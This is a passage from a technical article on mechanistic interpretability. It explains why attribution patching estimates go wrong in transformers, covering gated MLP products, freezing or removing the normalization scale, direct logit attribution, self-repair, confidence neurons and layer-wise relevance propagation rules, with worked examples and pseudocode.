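For example, a model might have two such neurons, one for "John" with input 2 and one for "Mary" with input −3, and the metric might be the "Mary" neuron's output minus the "John" neuron's. If a patch swaps their inputs, the exact effect is 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92, and the estimate is −0.06 + 5.43 = 5.37. The total is only 37% too high, but all of it comes from switching off the "John" neuron. If the rest of the model used only the "Mary" neuron, the estimate would be −0.06 and the exact effect 1.96. Real neurons are rarely this clear-cut, but estimates for MLP0 can be unpredictable as well as inaccurate for the same reason, because the error depends on which of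 the patched neurons affect the metric.

### Gated MLP layers

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLP layers that compute each hidden value as a product. In the version called SwiGLU, a layer with input x computes

MLP(x) = W₂ (SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx).

The matrices W and V each map the input to a vector. The layer applies SiLU to the first vector, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and uses W₂ to map the product back to the width of the residual stream. GeGLU is the same with GELU in place of SiLU. The factor that goes through the activation function is called the gate because it can zero out the other factor by going to zero.

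Shazeer compared these layers with ordinary ones in models of equal size. After full pre-training, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.633 for GeGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, against 1.679 for GELU. A version that multiplied the two lists without an activation function reached 1.648, so most of the gain seems to come from the product. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that major model families, including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, have since adopted SwiGLU. Google's Gemma 2 models use GeGLU.

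### The term that the gradient omits

Write a for the gate and b for the other factor. If a patch changes them by Δa and Δb, the product changes by

(a + Δa)(b + Δb) − ab = b·Δa + a·Δb + Δa·Δb.

The gradient supplies the first two terms, each of which changes one factor and holds the other at its old value. It omits Δa·Δb, the effect of changing both. With a = 2 and b = 3, the product starts at 6:

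| Patch | Exact change | Gradient estimate | Omitted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors to zero | −6 | −12 | +6 |
| Both factors doubled | +18 | +12 | +6 |
| Only a doubled | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| a to 3, b to 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Setting either factor to zero reduces the product from 6 to 0. When both are set to zero, the gradient estimate adds the two losses and predicts a drop of 12, but the product still falls by only 6. The half-rule in relevance propagation corrects this double counting by halving the gradient at a product. When both factors double, the estimate is too small instead, because it omits the product of the two increases.

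The estimate is exact if only one factor changes, but a patch to the residual stream usually changes both, because both depend on the same x. The error depends more on the size of the changes. If both factors grow by 5%, the exact change is 10.25% of ab and the estimate is 10%. If both grow by 50%, the exact change is 125% and the estimate is 100%.

When the gate starts closed, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the gate a goes from 0 to 2 while b, the value it multiplies, goes from 3 to −3. The product changes by −6, but the estimate is 3 · 2 + 0 · (−6) = +6, because it multiplies the change in a by the old value of b. If both factors start at zero, the estimate is zero however much they change.

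In a real SwiGLU neuron, this error adds to the error from saturation. Suppose the input to the gate rises from −3 to 2 while b rises from 1 to 3. The neuron's hidden value goes from −0.14 to 5.28, a change of +5.43. The gradient estimate is −0.44 − 0.28 = −0.73, because it gets the gate's change wrong and omits the product term. Correcting only the gate's change, to 1.90, would give an estimate of 1.90 − 0.28 = 1.62, less than a third of the actual effect.

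### Measurements on gated models

Patching the hidden value after the product avoids the neuron's own gate, just as patching after GELU avoids the activation function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, recommend this location because the relevant information is more concentrated there, not because of curvature. They looked for the smallest sets of components that reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model, matches verbs to subjects. Sets chosen from hidden values were about 100 times smaller than sets chosen from the entries of the MLP layers' outputs. The gradient estimate for the whole layer is the same at both places, because only the matrix W₂ separates the hidden values from the layer's output.

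The errors that remain after the product can be small. Zhang and colleagues patched single MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and summed the absolute errors of plain attribution patching over each layer. These came to 1.5% of the summed absolute effects on IOI, 1.8% on completing facts and 1.4% on subject-verb agreement. Across Gemma-2-9B and two larger Qwen3 models, the average error was at most 2% in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The other two needed only 16 exact patches per layer to reach that level. Although each of these models has dozens of gated layers, the gates after the patched neuron evidently add little error when the patch is this small.

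For the outputs of entire MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, another SwiGLU model, however, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 45.6%. These patches also enter after the layer's own product, so the error arises in later layers, which receive a much larger change than a single neuron would cause.

The gap between 2% and 46% overstates the difference between neurons and layers. A median gives a component with a negligible effect as much weight as an important one, whereas dividing summed errors by summed effects gives most weight to components with large effects. The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues used matched pairs, while the Qwen2.5 figure comes from prompts with a random token substituted. Neither figure isolates the error that a gate adds to the estimate. Measuring this would require repeating Zhang and Wang's GELU comparison on a gated model, with patches to the inputs of both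 factors and to their product in the same neurons.

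## Does freezing or removing the normalization scale fix the estimate?

Layer normalization is the easiest of these nonlinearities to remove from the calculation, because its only nonlinear step is division by one number per token. Nanda suggested freezing that number, which means treating it as a constant. Freezing fixes the estimate if the patch rotates the residual vector without changing its length, but can make the estimate worse if the length changes. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without the scale, but attribution patching was no more accurate than before in the model they tested.

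### Freezing in the gradient and freezing in the patched run

One option is to freeze the scale in the gradient only:

```
def norm(x):
    scale = sqrt(mean(x * x))
    return x / stop_gradient(scale)

gradient    = backward(metric(run(prompt)))
estimate    = dot(delta, gradient)
true_effect = metric(run(prompt, patch)) - metric(run(prompt))
```

The function stop_gradient returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. The patched run in the last line still computes a new scale, so freezing changes the estimate but not the true effect.

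The other option, full freezing, also holds the scale fixed in the patched run:

```
saved_scale = scales recorded in run(prompt)

def norm(x):
    return x / saved_scale

gradient           = backward(metric(run(prompt)))
estimate           = dot(delta, gradient)
fixed_scale_effect = metric(run(prompt, patch)) - metric(run(prompt))
```

The gradient and the estimate are the same as in the first version, but the last line now measures the effect the patch would have if every layer kept dividing by the old scale.

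It is easy to switch from one version to the other by accident. Nanda mentions freezing the scale either with a stop-gradient in PyTorch or by overwriting each scale with its stored value in the interpretability library TransformerLens. If the stored values stay in place during the patched run, the "exact" patch also uses the frozen scale, so an estimate that matches it may still be wrong about the unmodified model.

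### When is a frozen scale exact?

In the two-dimensional example, x was (3, 4), with length 5, and the metric was the sum of the two entries of x/|x|. With the scale frozen at 5, the gradient is (1/5, 1/5) = (0.2, 0.2), and the results for the three patches are as follows.

- Replacing x by (5, 0), a change of (2, −4), gives −0.4. This is exactly right, whereas the ordinary gradient gave +0.16.
- Doubling x gives +1.4. The true effect is 0, which the ordinary gradient got right.
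- Adding (−8, 6) gives −0.4, the same as the ordinary gradient, against a true effect of −0.95.

With full freezing, the measured effects in the patched run would be these same three numbers, −0.4, +1.4 and −0.4, so the estimate would look perfect in every case.

To see when freezing works in general, let the metric be f(x) = w · x/|x| for some readout w. Write x′ for x + δ, and s and s′ for the lengths of x and x′. The frozen estimate is w · δ/s, which equals (s′/s) · f(x′) − f(x). Subtracting the true effect, f(x′) − f(x), leaves

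frozen estimate − true effect = (s′/s − 1) · f(x′).

The estimate is therefore exact if the patch preserves the length of the residual vector, or if the metric is zero after the patch. For the doubling, the formula gives (2 − 1) · 1.4 = 1.4, as above.

The error of the ordinary gradient has one more term, where u is again the unit vector along x:

ordinary estimate − true effect = (s′/s − 1) · f(x′) − (u·δ/s) · f(x).

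For a tiny patch, the two terms on the right cancel, because s′/s − 1 is almost equal to u·δ/s and f(x′) is almost equal to f(x). Freezing deletes only the second term, so the frozen estimate can be wrong even for patches small enough that the ordinary gradient is almost exact. For one hundredth of the swap, δ = (0.02, −0.04), the true effect and the ordinary gradient estimate are both +0.0016. The frozen estimate is −0.004, which has the wrong sign, even though the same frozen gradient is exact for the full swap.

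Freezing thus suits large patches that keep the length about the same. A patch to the whole residual stream may well do so, since it swaps vectors from the same position in prompts that share most of their words. The effect of any remaining difference in length depends on the metric. Suppose the new vector is 5% longer than the old one. If the metric is a logit difference that goes from −3 to 3, the frozen estimate is off by 0.05 · 3 = 0.15, out of a true effect of 6. If the metric is the logit of "Mary" alone, going from 15 to 18, the error is 0.05 · 18 = 0.9, out of a true effect of 3.

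All of this applies to a single normalization followed by a linear readout. In a full model, a patch's effect passes through many normalizations, and the frozen gradient is exact if the patch leaves every scale on its path unchanged and everything else on the path is linear. Freezing the scales does not make the rest of the path linear.

### Direct logit attribution

Freezing the scale was common practice before anyone applied it to attribution patching, because it lets researchers split a logit into parts. If the final scale is constant, the logit is a linear function of the last residual vector, so it is a sum of one contribution per component, plus a constant from the biases. Direct logit attribution computes each contribution by dividing the component's output by the scale from the unpatched run and taking the dot product with the token's row in the final matrix.

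The ordinary gradient is perpendicular to the residual vector, so multiplying each component's output by it would give contributions that add up to zero instead of to the logit.

However, a component's contribution under a frozen scale is not the effect of removing it. Suppose the residual vector (3, 4) is the sum of two outputs, (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the readout is (1, 1) as before. Direct logit attribution assigns them 3/5 = 0.6 and 4/5 = 0.8, which add up to the metric's value of 1.4. But removing (0, 4) leaves (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0), so the metric falls only to 1. It also falls to 1 if (3, 0) is removed instead. Removing either component therefore lowers the metric by 0.4, and the two effects add up to 0.8.

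Baroni and colleagues measured a 49% gap between the two quantities for attention heads in GPT-2 Small by recomputing the scale. This gap is the error of direct logit attribution as an estimate of a head's direct effect, the part of the effect that doesn't pass through later layers. Direct logit attribution is exact by construction when it is used to divide up a logit that the model has already produced, but it can be far off as a prediction of what happens when a head's output is removed.

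### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended the same idea from the last layer to the whole network. To replace the MLP layers, they trained a substitute made of features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, in which an edge shows how much one feature contributes to the input of a later one.

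To make these contributions add up, they froze everything nonlinear between features. They held each normalization scale and attention weight at its value on the prompt, and blocked the gradient through the original MLP layers. An edge is the source feature's activity multiplied by the resulting derivative of the target's input. The input to every feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

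With a correction term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, this frozen model gives exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that it diverges from the original elsewhere, like any Taylor approximation. To measure this, they made the same changes to activations in both models. One layer later, the effects were still similar, with a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, but the differences compounded over further layers. The direction of the change deteriorated gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, which they suspect is because of the missing normalization. They did not test this separately, and the frozen attention weights and the substitute for the MLP layers also contribute to the mismatch.

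The estimates matched the order of the effects better than their size, and well enough to choose which features to check. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later feature of switching off the earlier one in the original model.

Freezing also removes some mechanisms from the graph. In a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", a model that reaches the word "Aunt" again will predict "Sally". The graph for this prediction shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why an attention head attended to it, because freezing makes the attention weights constants. For the same reason, a feature that influenced the logits only by changing a normalization scale would have no edge to them.

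### Self-repair through the final normalization

Nanda considers freezing the normalization scale principled if the model does not use normalization to perform computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. He leaves open which is the case, and doubts that attribution patching is the right tool for finding out.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later found that the normalization scale has an effect whenever a head is removed. Self-repair is the tendency of a model's output to change less than the loss of a component would suggest. GPT-2 Small's backup heads are one cause. In models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of single heads with their output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit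 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.3.

Some of this repair happened even where no later attention or MLP layer could have caused it. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual vector, because the head's output often points the same way as the outputs of other components that favour the same token. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write this as

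Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where S and S′ are the scales before and after the replacement, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, computed with the old scale.

Even a small change in the scale can make the frozen estimate inaccurate. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. With the scale frozen, the estimated fall is 0.5. The ordinary gradient accounts for the change in scale, and if the vector has shortened because the head's output lay partly along it, the first-order estimate is also about −0.21. With a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the true change would be −0.45, and the frozen estimate would be nearly correct.

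Ratios were usually above 1. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

It is less certain how much of the self-repair normalization explains overall. For each token, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0% and 100%. The average was around 30% across many layers. Elsewhere, they say that normalization explains up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, normalization would account for 0.15 by the first figure and at most 0.09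 by the second. Rushing and Nanda describe the number as directional, meaning that it shows the effect exists but doesn't measure it precisely.

These results can support either kind of freezing, depending on what one wants to know. Rushing and Nanda suspect that the repair is a mathematical side effect of putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself, and they suggest freezing the normalization while removing a component as one way to limit it. This is full freezing, which is reasonable for finding out what the head writes towards the answer. But when the aim is to predict the result of an ordinary patch, full freezing leaves out the side effect, which is part of that result.

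### Confidence neurons

Confidence neurons are harder to dismiss as a side effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that these neurons, which they call entropy neurons, affect the output through the normalization scale on ordinary text.

One experiment replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the final normalization scale adjust and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed greatly, and in some cases holding the scale fixed left only a small fraction of the effect.

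The explanation is in the matrix that turns the residual vector into logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively into these directions, so their main effect is to lengthen the residual vector. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier passage, the neurons lower the probability the model assigns to the repetition continuing, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

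Direct logit attribution and the gradient with the normalization scale frozen both assign these neurons almost no effect. The ordinary gradient does somewhat better if the neuron is strongly active in the unpatched run, because its output is then already part of the residual vector. Switching the neuron off therefore changes the vector's length to first order, and the gradient captures part of the effect.

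The choice between the two kinds of freezing matters most for confidence neurons. If only the gradient uses a frozen scale, a confidence neuron gets a low estimate, but an exact patch would still reveal its effect. With full freezing, the exact patch shows no effect either. A researcher who validated the estimates with full freezing would wrongly conclude that these neurons do nothing.

### Removing the scale from GPT-2

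One alternative is to use a model without the normalization scale. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), Heimersheim removed layer normalization from GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

They replaced the scale σ with a constant, the average of σ over all tokens in a batch of training text. This differs from freezing, which uses each token's own scale and so leaves the unpatched run untouched. An average is wrong for nearly every token, and putting it in everywhere at once damages the model beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore removed one normalization at a time and continued training after each step until the loss had settled:

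1. They began with ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.
2. They removed the normalizations in front of the MLP layers, from the first block to the last.
3. They did the same for the attention layers, treating the normalization of the queries and keys separately from that of the values.
4. They removed the final normalization last.

An additional training loss kept the spread of the residual vectors similar from one position to the next. The small model did not need it, but the procedure failed on the larger ones without it. Even with this loss, training remained unstable, and gradients exploded most often while the normalization of the values was being removed. The procedure took 300 to 800 training steps, which used between 0.3% and 1% of the original training data.

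Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control version of each model for the same number of steps with normalization in place, to separate the effect of removing normalization from that of extra training. The table shows the prediction loss on The Pile, a large public text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with normalization | Fine-tuned, without normalization |
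|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the original models, and by 0.01 to 0.06 compared with the controls. Longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. A tiny number of sequences caused this, and the median loss was 1.09, against 1.01 for the original.

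The models without normalization were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The loss of the confidence neurons is a likely cause, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is large enough to suggest other causes as well.

An earlier version of the paper concluded that layer normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that it is not essential in these models. The narrower claim is better, because a model that can learn to do without the scale may still have relied on it before, as the confidence neurons did. That removing the scale does little harm after such learning therefore does not show that freezing it is harmless in the original model.

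Removing the normalization scale eliminates the error in direct logit attribution. The average error fell from 49% in the original GPT-2 Small to 0%, while in the control it rose to 58%. The error must be 0% because, with a constant scale, a head's contribution equals the effect of removing that head.

### Attribution patching without normalization

The same models allowed a direct test of Nanda's explanation for the poor residual stream estimates. If normalization is the main cause, removing it should improve the estimates.

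Baroni and colleagues ran activation patching and attribution patching on three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, the fine-tuned control and the one without normalization. They patched the residual stream before each block, one position at a time, because the estimates are known to be poor there. They did not test heads, neurons or the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. They used 480 IOI prompts with varied names, places and objects, paired with counterparts in every possible order of the names, and measured effects with a normalized logit difference.

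For each layer, they added up the absolute errors of the estimates over all positions, then subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization had helped. The average over the layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so if anything the estimates were very slightly worse. The pattern across layers was much the same in all three models. The conference version also reports that accuracy does not significantly improve.

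Baroni and colleagues conclude that the attention softmax and the MLP layers must be the main limit on accuracy. That would fit the calculation for the final normalization, whose error was too small to explain a complete breakdown. It also counts against Nanda's account of patches near the last layer. In the model without normalization, the direct path from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so removing normalization should have helped most in the late layers.

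However, the evidence is more limited than that conclusion suggests, because it comes from one task and one type of patch in the smallest GPT-2 model. There are also two problems with what the test compares.

Removing normalization also changed the rest of the network. It silenced the confidence neurons and kept the first token's residual vector at an ordinary length. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45% in GPT-2 Medium. The fine-tuned control does not account for these changes, because its layers did not have to adapt to inputs without normalization. Some of the adaptation could make a linear estimate worse. If a patch makes the residual vector 20% longer, normalization cancels the increase before the next layer receives it. Without normalization, the input to every neuron grows by 20% (apart from its bias), and so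 do the queries and keys that determine the attention weights. The patch then moves the inputs to GELU and the softmax further from their original values. Removal may therefore have eliminated one source of error and enlarged the others, leaving the total about the same.

The errors from different nonlinearities can also cancel, as the curvature terms for a sequence of layers do. So even if freezing or removing the normalization scale leaves the total error unchanged, normalization may still have contributed to the errors in the original model.

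A more direct test would keep the original weights, freeze the scale only in the gradient, and compare the estimates with ordinary exact patches. Baroni and colleagues did not include this comparison. Relevance patching comes close because one of its rules freezes the scale in the gradient, but it also changes the treatment of other nonlinearities.

It is also unknown whether the result holds for other architectures. Baroni and colleagues began to adapt the procedure to the Pythia models but ran out of time, and their conference slides list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) instead phases normalization out during training, with a single gradual schedule for the whole network rather than one layer at a time. By default it keeps the final normalization to stabilize the size of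 the activations, though an extra training loss allows that one to be removed too. A model that kept it would still have the step that makes direct logit attribution inexact and confidence neurons possible. But its inner layers would have developed without normalization during their original training, so repeating the IOI test on such a model would avoid the disruption of removing normalization from a finished one.

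## How do relevance-propagation rules handle normalization, activations and gates?

Relevance patching treats the normalization scale as a constant in the gradient, and it also changes how the gradient passes through attention weights, activation functions and products. These changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that divide a model's output score into shares and pass them backward, layer by layer, to the inputs. Researchers use LRP mainly to explain single predictions, such as by marking the words that led a model to classify a film review as positive. Because LRP's shares divide up an output the model has already produced, they may not predict how a patch would change that output.

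### Shares in a linear layer

Take a layer with two inputs and the output z = 3x₁ − x₂. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then z = 6 − 3 = 3. LRP gives each input its own term of the sum, so x₁ gets a share of 6 and x₂ a share of −3. If z is a neuron deep inside a model, with a share R(z) of the model's output, its inputs divide R(z) in the same proportions:

R(xᵢ) = (wᵢxᵢ/z) · R(z)

For R(z) = 12, the shares are 24 and −12. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares.

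The shares of x₁ and x₂ always add up to R(z), a property called conservation. If it holds at every layer, the shares of the model's inputs add up to its output score. Conservation limits the choice of rule but does not determine it, since shares of 2 and 1 would also add up to 3.

If a layer adds a bias, the bias also receives a share of the relevance, which is not passed further back. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input shares add up to the output exactly only if all biases are zero, so setting them to zero is a good way to test an implementation. Most implementations also add a tiny constant to z in the denominator, because the division becomes unstable when the terms of the sum nearly cancel.

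### Gradient times input

In the example, each share is the slope of the layer times the input, 3 · 2 and −1 · 3. A method called gradient times input applies the same formula to a whole model:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

With the sign reversed, the sum of these shares is the attribution patching estimate for replacing x with zero, because δ is then −x.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used the chain rule to rewrite gradient times input as a rule for passing shares from a layer's outputs y to its inputs x:

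R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

For a linear layer, the derivative is the weight, so the formula is the LRP rule above. For any other layer, we can use the formula to check whether the total stays the same. It does for ReLU, whose slope is 1 when it outputs z and 0 when it outputs 0, so slope times input equals output. Gradient times input therefore conserves shares in a bias-free network of linear layers and ReLUs. Transformers contain several operations that do not keep the total the same.

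### Normalization

As the derivative of x/|x| showed, the gradient is perpendicular to the residual vector x if x affects the metric f only through normalization (ignoring the small constant ε). In terms of shares, this means

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0.

The shares before the normalization therefore add up to zero, whatever the total after it. For x = (3, 4) and a metric that sums the entries of x/|x|, the shares after normalization are 0.6 and 0.8, which total 1.4. The gradient at x is (0.032, −0.024), so the shares before normalization are +0.096 and −0.096.

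Ali and colleagues showed that the fraction of the total relevance that survives LayerNorm is exactly ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the entries of x. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, that is about one part in a million.

In a full transformer, the residual stream carries some of the relevance around each normalization, so the total relevance at the input can be nonzero, but it may have little to do with the output. Ali and colleagues plotted this total against the output for two models. In a transformer that classified images of handwritten digits, the totals from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

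Their remedy, the LN-rule, treats the normalization scale as a constant. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a fixed number, yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ/r, so yᵢ depends only on xᵢ and its derivative is γᵢ/r = yᵢ/xᵢ. Putting this into the formula for gradient times input gives

R(xᵢ) = (yᵢ/xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yᵢ) · R(yᵢ) = R(yᵢ).

Every entry keeps its share. In the example, x has shares of 0.6 and 0.8, the same as the normalized vector.

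LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which is a linear step that mixes the entries. With the scale held constant, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼxᵢ/(xⱼ − μ)) · R(yⱼ),

where cᵢⱼ is 1 − 1/d if i = j and −1/d otherwise. For x = (1, 3), the mean is 2 and the normalized vector is (−1, 1). If its entries have shares of −2 and 5, the rule gives x shares of −1.5 and 4.5. The individual shares change, but the total is still 3. (The added vector β takes a share like any other bias.)

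In code, the LN-rule is the gradient-only version of freezing. PyTorch's stop-gradient function is called `detach`.

### Attention weights

An attention head's inputs determine both the vectors it averages from earlier positions and the weights of that average, and gradient times input counts both effects.

Suppose a head attends to two positions that hold the numbers 4 and 0, and it scores each position by multiplying its number by a query of 0.275. The scores are 1.10 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 0 = 3. Gradient times input gives the first position 3 for its direct contribution and another 0.82 for its effect on the weights. The query also gets 0.82, so the total is 4.65 instead of 3. Ali and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the excess depends on twice the covariance between the scores and the vectors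 the head averages. In this example, the covariance is 0.82.

They proposed treating the weights as constants, which turns the head into a linear layer:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼxᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the weight that position j gives to position i. The first position now gets 3 and the second gets 0, as conservation requires. But the query gets no share, so the shares, like an attribution graph, do not explain why the head attended where it did. Detaching the attention weights implements the rule.

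With both rules, the input shares in the two models came much closer to adding up to the output. Ali and colleagues think biases probably explain the small gaps that remained. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that LRP methods for transformers had also violated conservation by ignoring the positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the text.

### Activation functions

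An activation function has one input, z, and one output, a, so conservation requires the input to receive all of the output's relevance. This is the identity rule, R(z) = R(a).

Gradient times input breaks the rule for smooth functions such as GELU. At z = 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but the slope times the input is 1.08, so the share grows by 29%. At z = −1, the output is −0.16, while the slope times the input is +0.08, so the share changes sign.

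The implementation factors GELU(z) as z · Φ(z) and detaches Φ(z). Backpropagation then treats Φ(z) as a fixed gate and computes the slope as Φ(z), which equals GELU(z)/z. Multiplying this slope by z gives the output. The rule thus replaces the tangent to the curve with the straight line from the origin to the current point. For SiLU, the detached factor is σ(z). LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a page in the documentation of an LRP software library, obtains the same slope by replacing SiLU's backward step with one that returns SiLU(z)/z.

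### Products

Let *h* = *ab*, as in a gated MLP layer. The derivative of *h* with respect to *a* is *b*, so gradient times input assigns to *a* a share proportional to the entire product *ab*. It assigns the same share to *b*, so the total doubles, as in the gradient estimate for setting both factors to zero.

The half-rule gives each factor half of R(h). Arras and colleagues implement it by splitting the product into two equal parts and detaching one:

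h = 0.5 · ab + [0.5 · ab] detached

The value of h is unchanged, but its slope with respect to a is now 0.5 · b, so a gets half the share. In a SwiGLU layer, the half-rule divides the share between the two factors, and the identity rule then passes the gate's half back through SiLU.

An older alternative treats one factor as a constant and assigns all the relevance to the other. Arras and colleagues trace this approach to earlier work on recurrent networks and note that holding attention weights constant is an example of it. Both rules conserve relevance, so conservation is not a reason to prefer either one.

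### All the rules in one backward pass

The following pseudocode contains the four changes for a model with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, leaving out the learned weights:

```
def norm(x):                              # LN-rule
    return x / sqrt(mean(x * x)).detach()

def attend(weights, values):              # constant attention weights
    return weights.detach() @ values

def silu(z):                              # identity rule
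    return z * sigmoid(z).detach()

def multiply(a, b):                       # half-rule
    return 0.5 * a * b + (0.5 * a * b).detach()

metric(run(prompt)).backward()
shares = x * x.grad
```

The rules change only the gradient, so the forward pass produces the same values as the original model. Linear layers and residual-stream additions need no change. To estimate patching effects with these rules, one multiplies the modified gradient by the patch difference δ instead of by x.

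A small example shows how the rules combine. Normalizing x = (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8). A gated neuron then applies SiLU to 5 times the first entry and multiplies the result by 5 times the second, so its output is SiLU(3) · 4 ≈ 11.4.

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +4.2 | −4.2 | 0 |
| LRP rules | +5.7 | +5.7 | 11.4 |

For gradient times input, the shares add up to 24.5 just after the normalization, because the product counts the output twice and SiLU adds a little more. Propagating back through the normalization reduces this total to zero, so the shares cannot divide up the output of 11.4. The negative share of x₂ still correctly indicates that increasing x₂ slightly lowers the output, because normalization then shrinks the first entry. The LRP shares do add up to 11.4, but they no longer describe how the output responds to a small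 change in x₂.

Ali and colleagues introduced the detach trick for normalization and attention, but used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the MLP layers. Arras and colleagues set out to prove that modified gradients give the same shares as the explicit LRP rules, and extended the trick to AttnLRP, a newer set of rules. Their code ran about 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. At the time, LXT computed the shares explicitly at each layer.

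### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) was designed to assign relevance to queries and keys as well, which is impossible if the attention weights are treated as constants. Its rules come from replacing each operation with its tangent at a reference point. Each input gets its own term of the tangent, and a leftover term contains the part of the output that those terms do not account for. The resulting rule depends on the choice of reference point and on how the leftover term is distributed or discarded.

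For the softmax, they take the tangent at the actual scores and let the leftover absorb part of the share, like a bias. With scores sᵢ and attention weights pᵢ, this gives

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σⱼ R(pⱼ)).

Arras and colleagues observe that this is the same as gradient times input for that one step. It does not conserve the total of the remaining shares. Achtibat and colleagues justify this lack of conservation by noting that a softmax over N scores outputs 1/N for each score even if all the scores are zero, so the scores cannot account for the whole output.

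In the attention example, the product of the first weight and the number 4 has a share of 3. AttnLRP splits this equally between the weight and the number. The softmax rule passes 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5) = 0.41 of the weight's 1.5 to the first score and nothing to the second, whose value is zero. The other 1.09 goes to the leftover. The first score is also a product, so the query and the first position each get half of the 0.41.

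Distributing the leftover 1.09 equally between the two scores would restore conservation, but it would give the second score a share of 0.55 when its value is zero. The next step back divides the share by the value, so the result explodes. Achtibat and colleagues saw this happen when a model answered a question about an article on Mount Everest. Distributing the leftover equally, or applying the identity rule to the softmax, produced shares as large as 10¹⁵. With AttnLRP or constant attention weights, the shares stayed between −4 and 4. The identity rule doesn't cause this problem for GELU and SiLU, because both output zero when the input is zero.

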